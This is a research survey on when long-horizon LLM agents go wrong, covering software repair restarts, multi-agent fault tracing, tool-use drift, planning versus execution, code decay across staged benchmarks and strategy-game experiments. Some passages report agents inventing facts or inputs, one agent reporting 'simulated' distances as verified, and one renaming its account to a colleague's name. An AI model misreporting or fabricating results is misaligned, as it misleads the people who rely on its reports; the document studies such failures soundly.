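V starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and falls to zero by the end of a failed run, so the losses add up to the starting value. Comparing neighbouring steps also keeps irrelevant early steps from seeming decisive, which can happen with simple reruns.

In one run, the agent had to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library. After step 5, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6, the agent ran a search that led it to the wrong part of the code, and none of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded. The search changed nothing on the computer, so it did harm by changing what the agent believed.

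Shen and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with its reasoning mode switched off on 47 failed software repairs, using an average of 331 continuations for each. The largest drop in the chance of success came at a median of 28% of the way through the run (27% for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B). In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit. A median of six steps later, the runs reached a point of no return, after which the researchers could be fairly confident that the chance of success was below 15%.

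This is stronger evidence for early trouble than labels are, because it comes from what the agent went on to do. It also suggests that the late labels in software repair often mark where a wrong idea becomes visible. A human annotator labeled 30 of the failed runs using the same rules as Rahman and colleagues. Shen and colleagues tested 10 of these labels, and at 5 of them the agent's chance of success didn't fall. It also didn't fall at 66% of the labels that four language models supplied.

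But only 17 of the 47 runs had what Shen and colleagues call a cliff, a single drop that accounts for at least half of the total decline in the chance of success. The other 30 declined through several smaller drops, which they call erosion. The smaller model had 20 cliffs and 40 erosions. An early commitment should produce a cliff near the start of a run, while a fatal independent slip should produce one at any point. Erosion is closer to what the drift account predicts, although several partly harmful choices could also produce it.

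The exact position of the largest loss is also uncertain. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the right step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Continuations that started later also had fewer steps left, which lowers their chance of success regardless of what the agent has done. When the researchers restored the full step limit for ten runs, the largest loss moved by more than three steps in four of them. Whenever it moved, it moved to a later step.

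The method works only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves. Shen and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B 150 tasks, eight times each. It solved 77 of them every time and 28 never, and those 28 produced about 58% of its failures. If the agent has no chance of solving a task at the start, no step can lower that chance, so no step in the run can be decisive in this sense.

*LoLBench* (2026) compared 28 agents on larger software systems, including some agents built on much newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes more of their failures to finding the right code than to any other phase, with editing second. This fits Shen and colleagues' result, since finding code usually comes before editing. But the order of the phases doesn't show at which step a run failed, and an agent can return to searching after a failed edit.

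The terminal and software runs that Zhao and Rahman labeled come from 2025 models, and only the science runs include any from 2026 models. The 21 systems in Zhao and colleagues' study passed between 19% and 45% of their tasks. Xie and colleagues' published comparison lists a score of 82.7% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later version of the test. At that pass rate, the constant-rate formula would put the median first fatal error 48% of the way through a run, compared with 37% for the older systems.

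## Early faults or gradual drift in research and tool-use runs

Two studies of agents that research questions or operate everyday software seem to disagree about when runs go wrong. In one, researchers traced failed runs backward and found that most faults arose near the start. In the other, a researcher compared each model's successes and failures on the same task, found no clear difference in the first half of the run, and concluded that agents drift gradually.

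### Faults near the start

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026; not the Wang group that built FLARE) illustrates an early fault with a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. Using the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking up the colleague. It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

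One study examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, 88 from Who&When and seven from a second public collection, to see where faults usually enter. For each run, a fresh copy of Claude read the whole record and noted the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the Who&When runs, this fault came a median of 18% of the way through.

| Kind of fault | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
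| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% |
| Invented a fact, a result or an input | 26% |
| Misread or dropped an observation | 11% |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8% |
| Faulty tool or interface | 7% |
| Defective task instructions | 4% |
| Problem in an outside system | 1% |

Not all of these early faults were bad plans. The largest group, 34 faults, arose while an agent was carrying out an action, compared with 24 while it was deliberating. Some of the clearest early commitments occurred only in teams. In about a fifth of the runs by automatically assembled teams, the manager gave its group a garbled or substituted task, so the agents that produced the answer never received the original question.

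The median fatal error came 18% of the way through a run. If the risk were the same at every step, the median would fall that early only if agents failed about 97.5% of their tasks. Wasted steps could explain part of the difference, since 23 of the 95 runs ended without any answer after a stall, a cut-off or an exhausted budget. Labelling only the earliest fault also makes errors appear earlier, because in 26 runs a second, independent fault also led to the failure.

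Wang and colleagues also report that the median distance from fault to symptom was 67% of the run. They define the symptom as the final wrong output or the end of the run, which makes a long distance less surprising. For their terminal runs, Zhao and colleagues instead used the first visible sign of trouble, which could come well before the end.

A language model did the annotation, and nobody has measured how often it agrees with human annotators using the same rules, which is an obvious weakness. The human labels that came with Who&When give a partial check, since Claude didn't see them. Claude chose the labeled step in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier step in 37 (by a median of three steps), and a later one in 11. Its choice was within one step of the human label in 66% of the short runs but only 45% of the long ones.

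When Claude chose an earlier step than the human label, it was usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the label marked the step that acted on it. In most of the 11 cases where Claude chose a later step, the agents had repaired the labeled error, and a different error caused the failure. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because an error can begin before the step whose correction would have saved the run.

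### Contrary evidence that agents didn't use

In 68 of the 95 runs, or 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

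In 32 of the 68 runs, the agent had reason to avoid the error from the start because the evidence was already available. In the others, the error may have been a reasonable guess that the agent should have revised later.

Human-labelled runs support the same conclusion. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven when nothing was visibly broken.

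A collection of failures can't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because it leaves out runs in which an agent notices a contradiction, corrects its belief and succeeds. Zhao and colleagues' terminal runs included successes, and in those the agents had usually responded to an error signal in time.

The same selection affects the result on recovery. Agents responded to trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but Wang and colleagues found that no response fully removed the error. Their definition almost guarantees this, because a fault counts only if its consequences reach the final failure. How recovery failed is more informative. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the same loop returned in another form.

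Some of the failures also had a cause outside the agents. In 16 of the 29 runs by hand-designed teams, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent, and the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The early faults in these runs may be real, but nobody can know whether the teams would have recovered if they had continued. Across the Who&When collection, 25 runs ended with such an answer, and human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of them.

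### The same model on the same task

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, avoided the lack of successful runs by using Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Notion and Google Calendar. Each of 22 models attempted each task three times. Lee used the 2,286 combinations of model and task that had all three runs:

| Result of the three runs | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
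| All succeeded | 286 | 12.5% |
| All failed | 1,485 | 65.0% |
| Mixed | 515 | 22.5% |

The combinations of model and task with mixed results form a natural experiment. The model and the task are the same in all three runs, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain why one run succeeded and another failed. The runs differ only in the random sampling of the model's words and in everything that follows from it.

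For each task, Lee identified the usual tools, meaning those that appeared in more than half of successful runs. To avoid circularity, the successful runs came only from other families of models. If T is the set of tools a run used and C is the usual set, the run's adherence is

A = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|

The score is the number of tools found in both the run and the usual set, divided by the number found in either. In one task, the agent had to create a milestone on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The usual tools were one that fetches data, one that writes a file and one that reports completion. A run that used exactly these three would score 1. A run that used only the data-fetching tool and one tool outside the usual set would score 1/4.

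Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on adherence, on average, than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The main analysis covered 488 of the model-task combinations that had both successful and failed runs, because the others had too few successful runs by other model families. The gap remained when Lee allowed for run length, and when Lee excluded tools that were obvious from the task's name. Lee estimates that a 0.060 increase in adherence goes with a 5.3-point increase in the chance of success.

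Lee then measured the gap at five points in the run, for the 454 combinations with enough data:

| Share of the run completed | Gap in adherence | Chance of a gap this large if there were no real difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | 74% |
| 25% | 0.011 | 12% |
| 50% | 0.012 | 9% |
| 75% | 0.015 | 4.3% |
| 100% | 0.039 | below 0.01% |

Lee argues that if one wrong tool call near the start decided the outcome, the gap should be large from then on. Two other results support Lee's view. When a model's first tool differed between its three runs, the less common choice succeeded 51.3% of the time. How early a run first called a tool outside the usual set had no detectable relationship with success.

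Off-path calls came in clusters. After one such call, the chance that the next call was also off-path rose by 22.7 percentage points, against a base rate of 18.1%. The rise was 24.7 points in failed runs and 20.7 in successful ones. Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift, in which each off-path call makes a return to the usual tools less likely.

Retries and difficult parts of a task could produce this pattern even if no call influenced the next, just as they could produce clusters of wrong steps. Agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run later succeeded. Even if each call influences the next, a 22.7-point effect on the next call shrinks to about 5 points on the second (0.227² ≈ 0.05) and about 1 point on the third. This effect alone seems unlikely to carry a deviation in the first half of a run through to the end.

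### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies mostly cover different failures. Based on Lee's counts, the mixed combinations contain 782 failed runs and the combinations that always failed contain 4,455, so the natural experiment covers about 15% of the failures. If a model misunderstands a task the same way on every attempt, all three runs fail and drop out of the comparison. Those runs could be some of the strongest examples of early commitment.

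Lee's measure can also miss commitments because it records which tools the agent used, but not what the agent asked them to do or what it believed. In the website run, the agent used the same commands to write pages in the wrong folder as it would have used in the right one. If the agent in the Alex Turner run reached the chat through a web browser, renaming its own account and looking up a colleague might both be recorded as clicks. An early false belief can also have no effect on which tools the agent chooses until much later, when the results stop making sense. Lee acknowledges that something unobserved in a run could cause both the unusual tool choices and the failure.

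The gap in the table hardly grew between 25% and 75% of the run (from 0.011 to 0.015), then more than doubled in the last quarter. Steady drift should widen it more evenly. Adherence falls when a usual tool is missing as well as when an unusual one appears, so the late jump may come from failed runs never reaching the tools that finish a job, such as the one that writes the final file. The lack of a clear gap at 25% is weak evidence that there was none, because the margin of error there runs from −0.003 to 0.024.

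Measuring progress as a share of each run also means that comparisons between runs of different lengths can match different stages of the job. In Lee's GitHub example, one run by the model GLM-4.6 succeeded in six calls. A failed run by the same model made the same first five calls, switched to a different fetching tool at the sixth, and made 32 more off-path calls without ever writing the file. The halfway point is three calls into the successful run but 19 into the failed one. The runs separated at one identifiable call, about 16% of the way through the failed run, although Lee presents the example as compounding drift. It is an extreme case, with an adherence gap of 0.694, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

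A more detailed record might reveal an earlier difference. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) also compared successes and failures of the same model on the same task. Its predictors used signs such as error messages and the agent's wording, repetition and message length. It measured progress in turns, which avoids the problem with using shares of a run. A predictor's score is the chance that it rates a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing would score 50%.

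For three Llama 3 models on coding tasks, the score was 52% after two turns, 54% after five, 60% after ten and 65% after 20. The later figures cover fewer runs because many had already ended. For Qwen3-Coder, the score stayed between 49% and 50% from turn two to turn 20 in 67,074 runs on other coding tasks. The researchers also tried to predict failure from a model's internal activity, which might reflect a belief that never appears in its writing, but early predictions were still weak.

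These results extend Lee's finding that failing runs look much like successful ones at the start, but the failing runs may already contain an error at that point. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested their predictors on tasks not seen in training, so a predictor could learn general signs of trouble but had little chance to learn that a particular file was the wrong one to edit. Shen and colleagues' restarts didn't depend on recognizing the error, and they revealed early losses in software repairs. Most of those runs declined through several smaller drops, though, so drift remains possible there too.

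The two studies can therefore both be right about what they measured. Wang and colleagues looked for where the error began, while Lee looked for when the agent's choice of tools began to differ. If an early commitment did no visible harm until late in the run, the error would begin early but the tool choices would differ only later. Lee's results do count against a simpler version of the account, in which an unusual early action sends the run visibly off course. They don't show how many of the mixed runs had a hidden early fault, and Wang and colleagues can't tell how often successful runs contain one.

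Lee proposes copying a run three-quarters of the way through, then steering one copy back toward the usual tools and leaving the other alone. Making such copies at 10% and 25% as well, and letting the agent continue from each many times, would show whether the failed runs had already lost their chance of success while their tool use still looked normal.

### Is the weak point planning or execution?

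Research also seems to disagree about when a fault enters a run, which is a separate question from whether the fault is a bad plan or a badly performed action. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* introduces HORIZON, a benchmark for measuring how agents fail as tasks get longer. The researchers mostly started with tasks that GPT-5-mini could solve reliably, then lengthened them by adding necessary steps or joining tasks together. They collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet and used a language model to sort the 1,995 failures into seven types.

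| Kind of task | Success rate | Planning errors among failures |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 24.1% | 74.9% |
| Operating system | 40.3% | 36.7% |
| Databases | 36.9% | 79.3% |
| Simulated robot arms | 42.2% | 94.9% |

In the robot tasks, the GPT-5 models' success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% on progressively longer ones. If slips were independent and equally likely throughout, a task with a 41% success rate would have to be about 12 times as long as the shortest. The actual increase in length was probably much smaller, since the paper's example of such a collapse is a robot that can manage one step but not three. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, also reports that failures compound nonlinearly with task length. That alone is weak evidence about the cause, because independent, equally likely slips would also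 make success fall nonlinearly.

According to the HORIZON paper, the types of failure also change, with planning and memory errors becoming dominant on longer tasks. But its breakdowns are by kind of task and by model, not by length, so they don't demonstrate this shift. The mix of failures depends heavily on the model. Planning errors were the most common type for both GPT-5-mini (64.9% of failures) and Claude (46.5%). The second most common type was memory limits for GPT-5-mini (18.3%) and misjudging the state of the environment for Claude (32.5%).

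"Planning error" is a very broad category here, since it includes choosing or carrying out a single wrong action under a sound plan. For example, one agent that had to display a list of customers clicked "Export" instead, which counts as a planning error. In the robot tasks, the model wrote out every movement before the arms moved, so almost any mistake it made would be a mistake in the plan. It also couldn't notice a problem partway through and adjust, which may be one reason success fell so steeply.

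HORIZON has a separate type for early mistakes that later work builds on, but only 0.1% of operating-system failures, and none elsewhere, were assigned to it. These figures may be weaker evidence against the role of early commitments than they appear, because the researchers' rule for labelling their examples favours the nearest cause at the point where the run goes wrong. If the language model followed the same rule, it would seldom choose a type defined by a long chain of consequences.

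In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested three stages of an agent's work separately, using 104 tasks on live websites, instead of sorting failures afterwards. The stages were high-level planning, execution of each part of the plan through clicks and typing, and replanning when a part fails. To isolate execution, the researchers gave the agents good plans that a model had drafted from experts' notes and people had corrected.

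Even with these plans, GPT-5 nano completed every part of the plan in only 38.5% of tasks and succeeded in 36.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 17.3%. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go directly to a web address led to pages that didn't exist.

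GPT-5 nano's own plans were reasonably good. Those it wrote in ordinary language left out only 4.2% of the steps in the human plans, though they often added unnecessary detail. When it used a formal planning language, the results came close to those with human plans.

Independent slips could account for much of this. The human plans had about three parts on average, so a 73% chance of completing each part would produce a completion rate near 38.5% (0.73³ ≈ 0.39). But the models are small ones from 2025, and stronger agents may have less trouble with clicks and forms. Also, a language model judged success, and it agreed with people in 43 of the 50 cases the researchers checked.

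Replanning once improved results substantially for GPT-5 nano but much less for Gemini. The new plans were less like the human plans, but the agent could carry out more of their parts. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that planning works better once an agent has explored the site. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempt. The new plans were less like the human ones partly because an agent that kept its original plan had to list only the remaining steps.

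HORIZON and the web study therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The click on "Export" would count as a planning error in one and an execution error in the other. The web study gives better evidence about whether plans are the weak point, because the researchers supplied good plans and most runs still failed, but it doesn't show when those runs went wrong. In one failed run, an agent looking for jobs in the safety department clicked a link labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices. That is an execution error, but if the agent doesn't notice it is on the wrong page, everything it does next will depend on that mistake.

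## Design choices in software that agents extend over many stages

An agent's early choices in a software project can outlast the run in which it made them, because the next request starts from the code it wrote for the previous one. The choices that last longest are usually about architecture, meaning how a program divides its work among files and functions and what each part relies on the others to do.

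Choosing a software architecture is a commitment because each feature built on it makes it harder to change. A design can pass every test today and still make the next requirement hard to meet. Programmers call the extra work this creates later technical debt. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives an invented example in which a web application must send all its database queries through one module. An agent asked to speed up the product catalogue adds a cache that queries the database directly. The pages load faster and the tests pass, but anyone who later changes the database has a second place to fix.

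### A search tool that outgrows its first design

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with their own designs. It contains 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent starts with an empty folder and extends its own program at each checkpoint. The instructions describe only what the program must accept and return, so the agent has to design the internal interfaces, meaning the functions and data structures that connect the program's parts. The agent doesn't see the tests or the later requirements.

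One problem asks for a command-line tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or regular expressions (a notation for text patterns).
2. Support JavaScript and C++ as well.
3. Match patterns in the structure of the code.
4. Add selector rules and automatic fixes.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

At the first checkpoint, the tool can treat every file as plain text. At the third, a search for print($X) must find every call to print, whatever expression is in the brackets, and a name used twice in a pattern must match the same text both times. Regular expressions can't do this reliably when brackets are nested, so the tool needs a parser for each language. An agent that has written Python-specific logic throughout the program will face rewrites when the tool must support other languages, whereas one that has put that logic behind a common interface can add a parser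 without changing the rest.

Designing for Python alone isn't necessarily a mistake given the evidence available at the first checkpoint. Each search rule in the specification has a list of languages that may contain only "python", which hints that other languages will be added later. But in real projects, many features hinted at this way are never added, and an agent that prepared for all of them would write a lot of unnecessary code.

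### How the programs declined

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none completed any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This measure is strict because it includes all the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one unrepaired bug can make every later checkpoint fail. By a more lenient measure, which counts only the core tests for the current checkpoint, success fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold.

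The researchers also measured two kinds of decline in the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function f has a mass

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines in f)

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a CC of 20 and ten 25-line functions with a CC of 2. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones total 100, so erosion is 0.67.

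Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function had a separate but nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' code as it did between sampled commits (saved changes) in those projects. The growth rates are harder to compare than the averages, because a checkpoint adds a large feature to a young program, while a commit may change a few lines of a mature one.

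Better instructions improved the code but didn't stop the decline. The researchers tried two alternatives to the plain prompt on three GPT models. An "anti-slop" prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and a "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan before coding. For GPT-5.5, the results were:

| | Plain prompt | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints passing every test | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |
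| Checkpoints passing the core tests | 66.8% | 63.3% | 67.3% |
| Average erosion | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Average verbosity | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Cost per checkpoint | $1.51 | $1.68 | $1.61 |

Code quality still generally worsened from one checkpoint to the next, though the quality of GPT-5.4's code improved with the anti-slop prompt. The plan-first result is weak evidence about whether foresight would help, because the agent could plan only for the requirements it had seen.

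Cleaner code didn't lead to more correct programs either. Across the benchmark, the correlation between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was practically zero (−0.018). Erosion was weakly correlated with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167), but the number of lines predicted both cost and failure better. This weakens the claim that messy structure caused the failures, though the early design could still be at fault, because erosion measures tidiness, not whether a design suits the next request. For example, a tidy search tool built only for Python would score well on erosion until the checkpoint that added JavaScript.

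Success rates may also fall because later checkpoints are harder or because small bugs from earlier ones remain in the code. In other benchmarks, the agent's growing conversation could contribute too, but Orlanski and colleagues ruled that out by starting a new session at each checkpoint and carrying over only the files. They didn't test whether an agent would do better at a late checkpoint with someone else's code, because they thought replacing the agent's code would break the causal chain they wanted to observe. That is a good reason to leave the main runs undisturbed, but without a comparison run, nobody can tell how much of the decline comes from the code the agent inherited.

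### Starting late stages from a reference codebase

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *SWE-Milestone*. They divided the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development that may depend on earlier ones. Agents either worked through the milestones on their own accumulating code (the continuous setting) or started each milestone from the project's official code at that point (the independent setting).

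Scores exceeded 80% in the independent setting, but the highest score in the continuous setting was Claude Opus 4.6's 38.03%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% in the independent setting to 21.1% in the continuous one. Both settings used the same milestones, so their difficulty can't explain the gap.

The score combines two measures. Recall is the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares those repairs with the existing tests it breaks:

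Precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either is low. Over a project, recall kept rising almost steadily, while precision levelled off. Agents could still add features but increasingly failed to keep old ones working.

One ordinary bug could produce much of this pattern. The average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 existing ones. If an agent passes all 17 new tests but a bug breaks 50 old ones, less than 1% of the total, precision is 18/68, or 26%, and the score is 42%. If nobody repairs the bug and the same tests count as broken at the next milestone, the score stays low even if the agent makes no further mistakes.

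Deng and colleagues had a language model classify the origins of Opus 4.6's broken tests, and about 57% of the events traced back to logic errors, in which the agent changed the right thing but wrote faulty code. This is closer to accumulated bugs than to bad architecture. Human developers had also chosen the projects' initial designs, so agents made fewer basic structural decisions than in SlopCodeBench. Longer context could account for part of the gap too, because an agent in the continuous setting carries its history from one milestone to the next.

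*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each. It comes from a different group than the study that restarted software repairs. Most agents scored 22 to 40 percentage points higher when they built on a reference solution to the earlier rounds than when they built on their own work. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 78.9% with the reference code and 44.0% with its own.

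The scoring rules explain much of this gap. A run on the agent's own code stops at the first failed round, and all later rounds count as failures. Suppose an agent has a 78.9% chance of passing each of nine rounds, whatever code it inherits. In a single attempt, it would earn credit for about 37% of the rounds on average. The published score counts a round as passed if any of four attempts passes it, which would raise the figure to 74% if the attempts were independent. They probably aren't, because the same agent tends to fail on the same tasks. The observed 44.0% lies between these figures, so it could occur even if inherited code did no harm.

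### Unrepaired bugs in a growing feature

*FeatureArc* looks more closely at what agents inherit from earlier stages. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), from the technology company Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, gave ten agents 73 tasks, each of which followed one feature through 2 to 10 stages of a real project's history. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then one that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and then support for file input. The agent keeps the same session throughout, and nobody tells it whether it has passed a stage.

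Agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs, but the whole feature worked at the end in only 28.5%. The strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%. Some decline is inevitable when more stages have to succeed. Agents that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one about 70.1% of the time, which predicts 44.0% success on two-stage features (0.627 × 0.701), close to the observed 44.4%. The same calculation predicts 15% for five stages, but agents completed only 1.5% of features with five or more, perhaps because longer features were harder from the start.

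Failure at one stage strongly predicted failure at the next. Agents passed the new tests in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and only 22.6% of those that followed a failure. The gap was almost as large when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task (72.6% against 29.0%), so differences in task difficulty don't explain it. It also appeared within every agent's own results, so differences in strength between agents don't explain it alone. The researchers analyzed the runs and found that an earlier defect had contributed to 72.9% of failed later stages and was the whole cause of 47.1%.

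Agents overlooked the earlier error in 94.9% of stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so fixing many of these errors still took little work. Their own tests were of little help in catching errors. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage that followed a failure, the hidden tests for the new behavior passed only 24.5% of the time.

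These results support the idea that early errors persist and cause later failures, but the errors were mostly defects that a good test could have caught. Among runs that had passed every earlier stage, the success rate stayed between 66.6% and 77.7%, with no downward trend. It should have fallen if designs that seemed sound were making each new stage harder. However, the runs that reached later stages may have been easier, which could hide a decline. The instructions also specified the names and signatures of the functions that users would call, so agents had less freedom to choose a poor interface.

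Longer context seems to have mattered much less than an earlier failure. Success rates were 47.6 points lower after a failed stage, but only 5 to 6 points lower in stages where the system had compressed the conversation to save space than in other stages with similar numbers of tool calls. Among runs that had passed every earlier stage, success was 6.4 points lower with the longest accumulated instructions than with much shorter ones.

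### The same task from two histories

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether agents' code itself makes later work harder. The study took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and gave agents each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. The instructions, tests and model were the same in both runs, and every task began in a new session, so longer context could not explain a difference between the runs.

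Across 1,996 pairs of runs, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance probably doesn't explain the later gaps.

Pan and colleagues then separated cases where the agent's earlier code already failed tests from cases where it passed them all. In the percentages below, a task counts as successful only if the agent solved it and every earlier test also passed.

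| Later tasks | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's earlier code failed some tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's earlier code passed all tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| Passed all tests, and the next task was not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

The 1.9% is low partly by definition, because an inherited failure counts against the agent until it is repaired. But agents also solved the new request itself 7.6 percentage points less often on those tasks. In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous stage, so the problem was missing work.

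When the agent's earlier code passed its tests, it was about as good a starting point as the developers' code. The last row shows a 2.7-point difference in favor of the agent's code, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 6.1. None of the six properties that Pan and colleagues measured, including the size and complexity of the earlier change, predicted when the agent's code would hurt the next task. But there were only 36 such cases, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

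This is good evidence against a general penalty for building on agents' code, at least for small changes. But it hardly tests architecture, because the developers' change for a typical task covered 17 lines, the projects already had established designs, and each sequence ended after three changes. Dividing up a new program poorly might cause no trouble until much later.

Some failures look like the result of a poor design choice. In one project, the first task was to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers defined replacements for outdated features once, for the whole file. The agent updated those features only inside the one function that the task used. It later solved a follow-up task when it started from the developers' version, but failed the same task when it started from its own. This is only one pair of runs, and either could have gone differently on another attempt.

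### Whether agents copy earlier choices

Even a minor early choice can spread if agents imitate the code they find. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with choices that didn't affect whether the program worked, such as whether to return an ID as a number or as text. They asked four agents to add a function to a small web application, and the tests accepted either option.

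With no relevant examples in the code, agents chose the same option in 359 of 360 trials. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed it, also in 359 of 360 trials. The instructions in those trials told agents to follow the project's conventions, so the agents were obeying instructions as well as imitating code. Three examples led agents to adopt the pattern in 347 of 360 trials when the examples were in files for the same kind of data, but in 13 of 360 when they were in files for another kind.

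Zhu and colleagues then asked for an option that contradicted all the existing code, using two agents and two of the design choices. A written rule stating that it took priority over the existing code worked in 59 of 60 trials. A code example without the rule worked in 38, and with no guidance the agents never chose the requested option. In four open-source projects, adding a rule to the agent's standing instructions raised the number of successful trials from 0 to 117 out of 120.

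Agents copy earlier choices by default, but they rarely continue when someone clearly tells them not to. An early choice is therefore less binding than it looks if someone knows it needs to change, which is one reason for people to review designs. However, the experiment covered only new code. An agent that follows the new rule leaves the old functions as they were, so the project now has two conventions. Replacing an architecture also requires changing the old code, which is most of the work.

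### A direct test of the early design

Starting an agent from reference code instead of its own removes both the bugs and the design choices in its earlier work, so either could explain a better result. To separate the two effects, researchers could fix the agent's code until it passes every test, without changing its structure. They could then have the same agent attempt the next task in new sessions from the original code, the repaired code and the reference code. The difference between the results from the original and repaired code would measure the effect of the bugs, and any remaining gap between the repaired code and the reference would be better evidence about design. Pan and colleagues came closest to this by selecting cases in which the agent's code already passed its tests, but they didn't repair the code that failed.

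An experimenter could also vary the design directly by writing two first versions of the search tool that pass the same tests, one with Python-specific logic throughout and one with a common interface for languages. Agents would continue from each version many times, without knowing which they had. If the early design matters, the Python-only version should lead to more failures or higher costs when new languages are added. If the later checkpoints are simply hard, both versions should do equally badly.

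None of these studies ran either experiment, although many of the necessary materials exist. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), for example, includes a working reference version for every stage of its tasks, and its tests check that each version keeps the earlier behavior. Until someone varies the design while keeping the behavior fixed, the evidence that unrepaired bugs damage later work will remain much stronger than the evidence that poor architecture does.

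## Games where early choices pay off or cost many turns later

Changing an early choice while keeping everything else fixed is much easier in a game than in a software project. An experimenter can save a position, play on from it many times, and compare the results by a final score that the rules define. This directly measures the effect of an early choice, which researchers who study failed coding runs usually have to infer from the record. Strategy games also offer many choices that look poor at first but help much later.

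### Positions that look better than they are

In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) made such measurements in Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. (They are not the Liu group behind ToolAnchor.) Each player founds cities, researches technologies and raises armies. The game displays a running score for every player, based on things such as citizens, technologies and wonders (monuments that take a lot of work to build). The agent played against three of Freeciv's built-in computer players for up to 120 turns.

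Liu and colleagues call two positions a scoreboard trap if the one with the higher score now leads to the lower score at the end. To find out where a position leads, they load it from a saved game, let the built-in players finish the game eight times with different random events, and average the final scores. If Y(s) is that average for position s, then s₁ and s₂ form a trap when

score(s₁) > score(s₂) and Y(s₁) < Y(s₂)

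A pair counts only if its two averages differ by more than twice their combined standard error, which excludes differences that could easily be due to chance.

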